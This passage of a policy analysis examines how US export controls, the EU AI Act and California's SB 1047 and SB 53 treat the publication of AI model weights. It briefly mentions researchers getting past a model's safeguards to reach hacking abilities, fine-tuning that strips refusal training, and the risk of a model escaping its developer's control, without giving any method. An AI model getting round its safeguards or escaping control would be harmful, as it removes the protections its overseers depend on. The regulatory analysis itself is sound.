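Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for a course on computers and the law. Officials told him that he needed a licence to export the code in electronic form, but not to export a printed chapter containing it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the constitution's guarantee of free speech protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that code also performs tasks, and that the government's security interests might outweigh the programmer's right to publish it.

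Neither plaintiff in these cases won a final judgment striking down a licence requirement, though lawyers sometimes cite the cases as having settled that governments cannot restrict software. The Bernstein judges stressed that they were not protecting all software, and they left open the question of object code, the version that a machine runs and people rarely read. The full court then withdrew the ruling by agreeing to rehear the case. In January 2000, before that hearing took place, the government relaxed its rules, and the Junger court sent its case back to be considered under the new rules.

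Model weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, because nobody writes them to explain an idea and even specialists can interpret only parts of them. But researchers do publish weights so that colleagues can examine a result, and a court might protect that scientific purpose. A licensing law for weights would be more likely to survive a court challenge if it had narrow criteria, short deadlines and a right of appeal, since the Bernstein judges objected to the lack of all three.

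A milder option also comes from the relaxed encryption rules, which let people post source code freely if they told the government where to find it. A similar notice for weights would let officials know what was available, but they would have no time to test a model unless the notice came well before the release.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department applied export controls to model weights for the first time. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send abroad the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The bureau chose that threshold because models trained with less compute were already in use around the world and foreign developers could supply them.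 It wanted to keep the next generation of models from countries such as China, and it warned that a single stolen copy could spread everywhere.

The effect of the rule depended on what a company wanted to do with such a model:

| Action by a US company | Licence under the rule |
|---|---|
| Send the weights to a company in Brazil | Required, and refused by default |
| Send the weights to a Japanese company in Japan | Not required if security conditions were met |
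| Let foreign customers use the model online | Not required |
| Publish the weights for anyone to download | Not required |

The bureau gave several reasons for leaving published weights out of the export rules. It knew of no open-weight model above the threshold and judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. Publication also let small research groups study safety and defences against cyberattacks, and let small firms build products, such as translation tools, that need expertise the large developers lack. The bureau concluded that these benefits outweighed the risks for the moment, and promised to keep watching.

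The exemption also covered models that other people built on published weights. A developer could add at least 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of further training and keep the resulting model private without making it subject to the export control. The bureau considered this a relatively small amount, although Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's entire training used about as much.

Closed models also became exempt if they were less powerful than the best open one. The bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if they could download a better one. This argument from marginal risk makes sense for each model on its own, but the exemption meant that every stronger open release would also exempt a group of closed models. If someone published a model as capable as a typical closed model trained on 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the effective threshold for closed weights would triple, without the bureau deciding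 that the newly exempt models were safe.

Despite these exemptions, the rule would have made the companies with the most capable models, which kept their weights secret for commercial reasons, guard those weights better when they stored them abroad. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, therefore goes too far in arguing that the exemptions made the control largely symbolic. The rule would not, however, have stopped a developer from publishing its weights.

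### After the rule's withdrawal

Nobody had to comply with the rule, because on 13 May 2025, two days before its main obligations were due to begin, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. The administration argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and harmed relations with other countries, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025). The text stayed in the regulations for another year and a half. Pillsbury, a law firm, reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the government's auditors whether the press release announcing the change was itself a rule.

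Commerce formally removed the rule in November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the replacement deals with advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies use remotely. The replacement deletes the control on model weights without substituting another.

Commerce had meanwhile tried to control two closed models by letter. On 12 June 2026 it told Anthropic that the company needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. A US company had warned officials that researchers could get past the safeguards and reach the models' full hacking abilities. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June, a second letter allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos.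 Access to Fable returned on 1 July with more safeguards.

The letter covered online access, which the Diffusion Rule had deliberately left alone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) casts doubt on the letter's legal basis. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. The department also relied on a provision about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, for a requirement covering foreigners everywhere. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its authority.

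Commerce never published the letter in the Federal Register, where US agencies print their rules, so other developers had no official standard to work from. Similarly broad discretion troubled the judges in Bernstein's case, although here Commerce was restricting access to a service rather than the publication of a text.

The letter worked within days because Anthropic ran both models on computers it controlled. Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* contrasts these models with downloadable Chinese ones, which no American official can switch off.

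### How publication becomes a way out

The export rules exclude published information for good reasons. Once a document is public, requiring a licence to send it abroad achieves nothing. The exclusion also lets scientists discuss public results with foreign colleagues without seeking legal advice, and it spares the government most disputes about free speech. The EU AI Act has its own exemption for research, and the US testing arrangements of 2026 do not cover open models.

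Publishing a model's weights, however, both ends the export control on them and does the damage the control was meant to prevent. On an ordinary reading of the regulations, Anthropic could have escaped the June letter by publishing the weights of Mythos, which would have given every foreign intelligence service a permanent copy. The Commerce Department would no doubt have fought this, and Anthropic had no commercial reason to try it. The exemption matters more for developers that already want to release their weights, for example to attract users or to weaken a competitor that charges for access.

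Exempting published material from export rules also puts careful sharing at a disadvantage. Under the Diffusion Rule, a laboratory that wanted to send a powerful model's weights to ten safety researchers in India would have needed a licence, which officials would have refused by default. It could have posted the same weights online for everyone without a licence. Officials ran into a similar problem with the H5N1 papers, when sharing the details selectively proved harder than publishing them.

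A narrower exemption could keep papers, code and safety methods unrestricted while treating the weights of the most capable models separately, much as the Commerce Department treats files for printing guns. It would also need an easy way to share weights with vetted researchers, so that a laboratory with good reasons to share would not have to choose between secrecy and public release. The rule would still apply only to developers within the government's jurisdiction, so on its own it would achieve little more than a delay.

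## The EU AI Act: lighter duties for open models and an exemption for research

Publishing a model's weights often triggers the developer's duties under the EU AI Act, whereas it ended export controls on the weights under the American rules. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025. They cover anyone who offers such a model in the EU, wherever they are based.

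The Act exempts research until a model reaches the market. After that, developers who release a model openly have fewer duties than other developers, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls a systemic risk.

### Where research ends

The Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development (Article 2(6), reproduced in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws). Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development work on a model before it reaches the market or goes into service. This work must still follow other EU law, according to the fuller text on the website of the law firm Hannes Snellman.

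A physics group that builds a model to analyse its own experiments can rely on the exemption in Article 2(6) as long as it uses the model only for research. A company training a chatbot has a commercial purpose, so it must rely on Article 2(8), which exempts its experiments only until release.

Release here means "placing on the market", which means making a model available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give uploading a model to a public repository for direct download as one example. A company that posts weights for free therefore loses the protection of Article 2(8). The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the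 guidelines.

It is less clear whether the research exemption in Article 2(6) can still apply once a model's weights are published. A company might publish weights under a research-only licence and argue that research was the model's sole purpose. But it could not control what people did with their copies, and the licence would disqualify the model from the Act's separate exemption for open-source models. A university has a better argument, because giving weights away outside any commercial activity may not count as placing them on the market.

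The Act regulates models and the systems built on them, so researchers remain free to publish papers explaining how to train a model or make it safer.

Oversight of the largest models starts before release. A developer who expects a training run to exceed the Act's compute threshold for systemic risk must notify the Commission within two weeks. The Commission expects developers to estimate a run's total compute before it begins, since they have to reserve the computing power in advance. It should therefore learn of a large model much earlier than American officials learned of the bird-flu experiments in 2011. But the developer can start training without waiting for the Commission to respond.

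### What open developers need not do

The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech, for example, is too narrow to fall under the rules for general-purpose models.

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
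|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | No | No | Yes |

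To qualify for the lighter duties for open models, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. The information about use includes the model's capabilities and limitations and what other companies need to know to build the model into their products. The developer does not have to publish the training data or training code.

The Act's stated reasons for this relief are that open models help research and the European economy, and that their developers have already made a great deal public. But published weights do not show which books or websites were used in training, or whether the developer respected authors who had refused permission, so both copyright-related duties remain.

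The second reason is also a weak argument for waiving the documentation that authorities would otherwise receive. That documentation describes how the developer trained and tested the model and what the tests found, which nobody can learn from the weights. Officials can test an open model more easily than a closed one, but they may have to ask the developer for its own results. Article 53(3) requires open developers to cooperate with such requests.

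The Act's lighter duties for open models do not apply to models with systemic risk, because transparency is no substitute for reducing danger. A model that helps people build weapons will still do so even if its developer publishes everything about it.

### Licences and payment

A model qualifies as open-source only if its licence lets anyone obtain, use, change and pass it on for free, regardless of what its developer calls it. A ban on commercial use disqualifies a model, and so does a clause requiring companies with very many users to get a separate licence. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 has such a clause, for companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

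The developer may check who is downloading the model, as long as it does not unfairly discriminate, for instance by country of origin. It may also forbid uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and objective. But another passage of the Commission's guidelines allows no restrictions on use except requirements to credit the author and to share under comparable terms. A developer who wants to forbid military use, for example, cannot be sure which passage the Commission would apply.

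A developer loses the exemption if it charges for the model, even indirectly. This includes making the model free for academics but not for businesses, requiring users to buy support, and offering the model only on the developer's own website with paid advertisements. The Commission also counts collecting personal data as a charge, unless the developer needs the data purely for security. Developers can still give the weights away and sell optional extras, such as support or a premium version.

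### The systemic-risk threshold

The Act reserves its heaviest duties for models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. It presumes that a model is this capable if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The American state laws that followed set their thresholds ten times higher.

Two well-known open-weight models fall on opposite sides of the European line. Multiplying parameters by training tokens and by six gives:

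DeepSeek-V3: 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Llama 3.1 405B: 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The guidelines give this formula for "dense" models such as Llama, which use all their parameters for every token. For other designs, a developer can count the operations performed in training. As with Qwen3, only the parameters used for any one token count, which for DeepSeek-V3 means 37 billion out of 671 billion. Mistakenly using all 671 billion would give about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, and an error of that size would not move either model across the threshold.

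The two developers therefore have very different duties:

- **DeepSeek** needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, and must cooperate with the authorities. This assumes an acceptable licence, such as the permissive MIT licence that DeepSeek chose for its March 2025 version of the model.
- **Meta** has those duties too, and must also prepare both sets of documentation and appoint a representative in the EU. It must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. Its licence makes no difference, because the threshold overrides the exemption.

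Both companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply, because their models were on the market before the rules began to apply. The Commission will not make them retrain old models.

A developer must include in the total the computing power used to generate private training data, even data it later threw away. It can leave out failed experiments, safety tests and, if it distils its model from another, the training of that other model. A developer can therefore distil a capable model from a much larger one and report only a fraction of the computing power that produced its abilities.

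The Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria include the model's test results and its number of users. This power matters for models such as Kimi K2.5, which outscores GPT-4 but falls below the threshold. Designation is slower than an automatic threshold, though, because officials first have to notice the model and build a case. If the model is open, people may have copied the weights by then.

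A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is not among the most advanced. The Commission will consider test results but not safeguards as evidence for this, and it expects the standard for "most advanced" to rise as the field progresses. This could help open developers, whose models tend to trail the leading ones by several months. It also makes the category an imperfect measure of danger, because a model that can write working exploits keeps that ability when a better one appears, although by then it may add little to what attackers can already do.

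### When someone else changes the model

Anyone can alter an open-weight model, so the Act needs a rule for when modifiers take on a developer's duties. The Commission makes them responsible if they use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Their duties cover only their own changes, unless the original model posed a systemic risk. In that case, the modified model is also treated as posing a systemic risk, and the modifier must notify the Commission.

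For Llama 3.1 405B, the limit of a third of the original compute is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or roughly 5.2 trillion tokens of further training. Fine-tuning the model on 100 million tokens would use about 1/52,000 of that. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the limit and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

The rule spares thousands of small firms and researchers from paperwork, but it would almost never make someone responsible for removing a model's refusal training, because that takes very little computing power. However, the guidelines call the one-third figure indicative, and say a modifier can become a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could therefore try to hold someone responsible for a small but dangerous change, though it has given no example of doing so.

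Modifiers who cannot find out or estimate the original compute face a much lower limit. For a model without systemic risk, it is a third of 10²³ FLOP, about 33 times lower than the limit for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek published the size of its model and the amount of training data, so people who build on it can estimate the original compute and use more of their own before reaching the limit.

### The AI Office

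The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, is part of the European Commission rather than an independent agency. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, and its responsibilities extended well beyond these models. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts advises it and can formally alert it to a model that may pose a systemic risk. National authorities supervise many other uses of AI, but only the Commission can enforce the duties of general-purpose model developers.

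For the first year, the AI Office could not punish anyone. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that build products on a model can complain to the Office about the model's developer.

Article 93 also lets the Commission ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*). The Commission can order changes to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. A developer who refuses to comply risks a fine.

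The EU AI Act lets developers proceed unless the Commission intervenes, whereas Musk's 2017 licensing plan would have required companies to convince a regulator before they continued. If the Commission intervenes after an open model has been uploaded, it is too late to contain the weights.

### Recalling a model that people have copied

The Act defines a recall of an AI system as a measure to return it to the provider, take it out of service or disable it. Downloaded weights cannot be returned, and the developer cannot remotely disable other people's copies.

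A recall order could still limit ordinary commercial use of an open model. If the Commission issued one to Moonshot AI, the company could stop offering the model online in the EU and delete its own download page. Large repositories might remove other copies, and European businesses would probably be reluctant to keep selling products built on the model. But the order would do little to stop a criminal who had saved the file, and people outside the EU could go on sharing it.

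European legislators faced a similar difficulty in 2026, when they banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for this purpose and those whose providers fail to take adequate precautions. Under Recital 12 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, providers should respond when people get round their safeguards, but only with measures that are reasonable given how they released the system, for example as open source. The recital's standard for adequate precautions also refers to foreseeable workarounds that need no significant technical modification.

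The recital does not cover recalls of general-purpose models, but its reasoning might apply to them too. The Commission has to expect more of open developers before release if it can reasonably expect less of them afterward. The Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including before important decisions such as a release. But developers carry out these assessments themselves, and the Act does not guarantee that a public authority will test a model before anyone downloads it.

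### The Code of Practice

The Act states duties such as "assess and mitigate" in broad terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can meet them. Independent experts drafted the code, which was published on 10 July 2025 and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the Commission and the member states accepted the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

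The transparency chapter repeats the Act's exemption for open-source models. The safety chapter asks developers to choose safeguards that suit how they release a model and withstand attempts to defeat them, including by fine-tuning. This is a demanding standard for open weights, which anyone can fine-tune in private.

The Code is more lenient on security. Developers must protect the weights of a systemic-risk model against theft until they publish them. This commitment also does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights are already public. As under the AI Diffusion Rule, each stronger open release therefore loosens the security requirements for closed models.

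By August 2025 the signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and the French company Mistral, several of which also release open weights. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The leading Chinese developers of open models did not sign either.

Companies that refuse to sign the Code still have the same legal duties. They must show that they comply in another way, such as by comparing their own measures with the Code's, and the Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information and access to their models. Signatories can expect the Commission to focus on whether they keep their commitments, and it may reduce a fine because of those commitments. Because the makers of many leading open models have not signed, the Office starts with less information about them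 and has to request more.

### A formal model of openness rules

The European exemption rewards openness by lifting some duties. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to study how developers might respond to this reward. In the game, one company develops a general-purpose model and a second, the specialist, adapts it to a particular field. The two first bargain over how to divide the revenue. The developer then decides how open to make the model, and the specialist decides how much to improve it.

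Openness, *ω*, runs from near 0 for a closed model to 1 for a completely open one. The regulator sets a threshold *θ* above which a model counts as open, and a cost *p* for any model that falls short. If the model's performance is *α₀* before the specialist's work and *α₁* after it, the developer's payoff is:

U = [εω + δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p

The final *p* applies only if *ω* is below *θ*. The first term is the developer's income, where *δ* is its share of the revenue and *ε* is the value of the good reputation it gains from openness. The second term is the cost of documenting and releasing the model, and the third is the cost of running it for customers. A developer that opens its model gives up revenue but passes running costs on to users.

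Comparing a closed model with one just open enough to meet the threshold gives the cost at which the developer is indifferent between them:

p = θ[α₀ + (δ − ε − c)α₁]

Below that figure, the developer keeps its model closed. Suppose performance is 1 both before and after the specialist's work, the developer keeps half the revenue (*δ* = 0.5), *ε* is 0.1 and *c* is 0.01. To make the developer open its model even to 0.2, the regulator would have to impose a cost of 0.278. That is more than half of the 0.49 the developer would earn from a closed model without regulation.

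The main result is that the effect of a rule depends on how good the model is to begin with. If the model is weak, a moderate rule can benefit both companies, because a more open model is easier for the specialist to improve and there is more revenue to share. If the model is strong, the developer earns a lot by keeping it closed, so a rule that opens it mainly transfers money from the developer to the specialist. If the regulator demands too much openness for the penalty it sets, the developer keeps the model closed and pays the penalty. If the penalty and the required openness are both very high, the developer leaves the market.

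These results rest on strong simplifications. The model measures openness on a single scale, although releasing weights and releasing training data are very different decisions. It leaves out competition between developers, who may publish weights to weaken a rival. It also generally assumes that more openness and better performance are good, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator would have to consider safety risks too. The model can help predict how companies will respond to a rule, but it cannot determine whether they should publish the weights of a dangerous model.

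Applying the model to the AI Act suggests that the exemption has little influence on large companies. Here, *p* is roughly the cost of the documentation and the representative that an open developer avoids, which is small compared with the income from a successful closed model. Above the systemic-risk threshold, the saving disappears because open and closed developers have the same duties. The Act therefore does not encourage companies to open their most capable models. This is sensible, because those releases would do the most harm if they turned out to be a mistake.

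### Is the exemption too generous or the threshold too strict?

Some critics accuse AI companies of "open-washing", or advertising models as open-source while keeping essential design decisions secret. The Act could encourage this, because a developer can qualify for the lighter duties without publishing its training data or code. Singapore's framework for generative AI sets a stricter standard. According to Qiu and colleagues, open-source developers are expected to provide everything needed to retrain the model from scratch.

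Defenders of the Act can reply convincingly that the Commission's guidelines exclude many models that are open in name only, such as those with research-only licences. Their argument that the training summary covers part of what the weights leave out is less convincing, because a summary does not let anyone rebuild the model or check it thoroughly. Still, a company gains little by exploiting the gap, since it has to give away its weights to avoid some paperwork. The public also loses little, except that the authorities no longer routinely receive the developer's test results.

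Other critics think the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold is too hard on open developers. A company that gives its model away has less income to pay for risk assessments, and it cannot monitor how people use their copies. Reaching the threshold is also getting cheaper. DeepSeek put the computing cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research. At that rate, 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $17 million, which a well-funded public research consortium could afford.

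The case for equal treatment is that the danger comes from what a model can do, and that an open developer has fewer chances to correct a mistake. Developers can contest the classification, and the European Commission can change the threshold, which it says is under review. A higher threshold would spare smaller laboratories but miss more models like Kimi K2.5. The Commission would then have to rely more on designation and test open models early enough to designate them before their developers published the weights.

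## California's frontier AI bills and the New York and Illinois laws that followed

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have banned developers from releasing a very large AI model if it posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires developers to disclose how they manage such risks but lets them decide whether to release a model. New York and Illinois later passed their own laws.

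Neither California bill has an exemption for open models like the one in the EU AI Act. A developer that publishes its model's weights has the same duties as one that keeps them private, even though it loses control over what people do with the weights. Much of the argument over SB 1047 was about that loss of control.

### Which models SB 1047 covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and the computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A state agency could have changed the compute threshold starting in 2027. The cost threshold would have risen only with inflation unless the legislature changed it.

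Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, added the cost test in June 2024 to reassure smaller companies. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger thezvi complained that the cost test would soon be the only one that mattered. He cited a rough estimate by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $70 million, or $110 million on older rented chips. At the lower price, a developer could use about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP before the bill applied, and twice as much once prices halved. He still supported the bill because he expected the largest models to cost far more than $100 million.

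The most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of the bill's compute threshold, according to *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The bill therefore targeted models that nobody had yet built.

### Duties before training and release

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. It had to publish the protocol, with redactions to protect trade secrets and public safety. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them.

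Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and serious crimes that an AI system committed with little human supervision, if either caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. This made marginal risk part of the definition, because harm from a model that only repeated a public explanation would not count.

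The developer had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law, is the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. A court would have considered how good the developer's protocol was, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models.

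The bill would have let developers release models without official approval, so it was not a licensing system. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, including one member from the open-source community, would have approved the state's regulations and guidance but not individual models. Developers would have had up to 30 days after a release to send the attorney general a statement of compliance. The attorney general could still have asked a court to halt a closed model's service after a month, but by then thousands of people could have downloaded an open model.

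The attorney general could sue for a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that cost $210 million to train, the maximums would be $21 million and $63 million. These penalties applied only if a violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. Courts could also award damages or order a developer to stop.

### The objection about models that strangers change

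Opponents argued that the bill would make developers liable for what other people did with their models. In *Floor Alert* (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups told legislators that this was like holding an engine's designer liable for any dangerous product that someone later built around the engine, even if the engine had no defect. For example, someone else might fine-tune a model on data about biological weapons that the original developer had deliberately left out.

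The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, also objected that the shutdown requirement covered derivative models, even though developers no longer control a model once someone has downloaded it. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) quoted the group's open letter.

Wiener amended the bill several times in response.

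- **Shutdown.** The June version excluded models that people had obtained under a licence open to everyone, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. The final text simply limited shutdown to copies that the developer controlled.
- **Fine-tuning.** Early drafts set no limit on the original developer's responsibility for derivatives. An amendment in June transferred responsibility to anyone who fine-tuned a model with more than 25% of the original compute. The final bill required at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, costing more than $10 million.
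- **Causation.** In August, Wiener limited the bill to harms that the developer's model had caused or materially enabled. If an attacker could have done just as well without the model, its developer would not be liable.
- **Standard of care.** Also in August, he replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with "reasonable care".

In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin explained the August changes on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. He pointed out that no agency could lower the $10 million limit, so people who spent less than that on fine-tuning would never have duties under the bill.

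These changes answered the complaint about shutdown, but they also left the shutdown requirement with almost no effect on open models. As thezvi argued, they exempted open developers from the safety measure those developers were least able to provide. Another provision could have reached a few of the copies held by other people. It required operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model, including when those customers were running models.

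### What the amendments left unsolved

The amendments dealt less well with fine-tuning, because it can make a model dangerous with far less compute than the bill required before responsibility passed from the original developer to whoever did the fine-tuning. The Assembly committee had already noticed this in June. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP was nearly a third of the original compute. If the developer had used 13 trillion training tokens, the leaked figure for GPT-4, reaching the threshold would mean fine-tuning on about 4 trillion more. But OpenAI reported that its models began to behave differently after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, about one twenty-millionth of that amount.

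The final text also contained a gap, possibly by mistake. Wiener added the $10 million test to the definitions of both a new covered model and a fine-tuned derivative. On a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $500 was neither, so the duties concerning derivatives did not apply to it. A court might still have held the original developer responsible, because the developer's tests had to account for later modifications, including the removal of safeguards, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of materially enabling a critical harm.

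Developers also could not have protected themselves with a licence. Open licences usually disclaim liability, but the bill voided any contract term that shifted liability for a violation onto users.

The Chamber of Commerce asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if the developer could not rule out misuse by a third party. It could, because reasonable care does not require certainty. Suppose a developer removed a model's refusal training, fine-tuned it on dangerous material, and found that it still gave an attacker little help beyond what was already available. Publishing the weights would probably have been lawful. If the test instead showed that the model could substantially help an amateur build a biological weapon, refusal training would have been a poor defence because anyone could remove it, though the developer could still have offered the model online without publishing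 the weights.

SB 1047 would therefore have restricted open releases more than closed ones, as its critics said, but only for models with very dangerous abilities. The bill's supporters considered the difference justified because an open developer cannot correct a mistake.

Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, two Democratic members of Congress from California, expected a broader effect. They warned the speaker of the State Assembly that the bill would encourage developers to keep capable models closed, even though openness had produced many of the field's important advances (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They also thought reliable tests and standards did not yet exist, so developers would have had to guess what care a court would find reasonable. They wanted federal rules for the physical tools needed to make weapons.

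They also argued that Californians could download a model published in another state. A company that still did business in California could not have avoided the bill by moving, because the bill did not depend on where a developer was based. The argument is stronger for developers abroad who do no business in the state. As with the AI Diffusion Rule, the restriction would have gained some time before others caught up.

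### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected mainly that the bill used cost and computing power to decide which models to regulate. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions, used sensitive data or operated in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model.

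He rejected the idea that California should wait for a disaster or leave the subject to Congress. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He did not mention open-weight models or liability for changes other people make to a model.

His point about compute has held up well. Kimi K2.5, which outscores GPT-4, used only about 6% of SB 1047's compute threshold. Regulating AI by where it is used works less well for open weights, because a developer cannot know at release whether someone will use the model to write poems or run a power station, and so has to judge the model by its capabilities.

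### The expert report and SB 53

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models after the veto to advise on how to regulate them. The experts he turned to included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. The group published its final report in June 2025. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* says the report strongly emphasized transparency and reporting, and suggests that this encouraged Wiener to rewrite his new bill, SB 53, along the same lines.

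Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP but drops the test based on training cost. It also drops the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, the duty of reasonable care, the shutdown requirement and the annual audits. A developer can still face an ordinary negligence claim.

All developers above the compute threshold must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in their transparency reports.

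According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a framework must explain how the developer uses national and international standards, sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, and identifies and responds to safety incidents. Catastrophic risks include a model that escapes its developer's control or gives expert-level help with a biological weapon.

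The law lets each company set its own thresholds, but a company that breaks its own framework can be penalized by up to $1 million per violation. This gives outsiders something definite to check, but it also gives companies a reason to promise little, because it is much harder to show that a developer broke a promise only to weigh benefits against risks than a pledge never to publish weights above a certain level of risk.

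SB 53 also protects employees who warn regulators or their employer about catastrophic dangers or violations of the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). SB 1047 had similar protections, which even Lofgren and Eshoo supported. These protections matter more under SB 53 because the state relies on information from companies and has no auditor to verify it.

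Disclosure suits open developers better than liability does. They can describe their tests before they publish the weights, and they do not have to predict everything other people might do with the model. But a company can publish its report with the weights, so officials and outside researchers may have no time to respond before the model is released.

### CalCompute

California's lawmakers also wanted to help people who cannot afford to do frontier research. Both bills included a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, preferably based at the University of California, that researchers and start-ups could use.

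Under SB 1047, a 14-member consortium from universities, labour organizations, public interest groups and other bodies would have worked out what the cluster would cost, where the money might come from and who could use it. It would also have planned for staff to train and support users. All this depended on the legislature funding it in a later budget, and Lofgren and Eshoo noted that the funding source was unclear.

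SB 53 takes a similar approach. According to the California Legislature's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the law establishes a consortium to design a framework for a computing cluster, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes it as establishing the cluster itself. The value of this part of the law depends on whether the state builds the cluster, because researchers cannot train models on it until then.

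CalCompute could make open research more useful for oversight by giving academics the hardware to run large open models and test how fine-tuning changes them. At Clark's lower estimate, training a model with 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $700,000, which a state can afford much more easily than a university department can.

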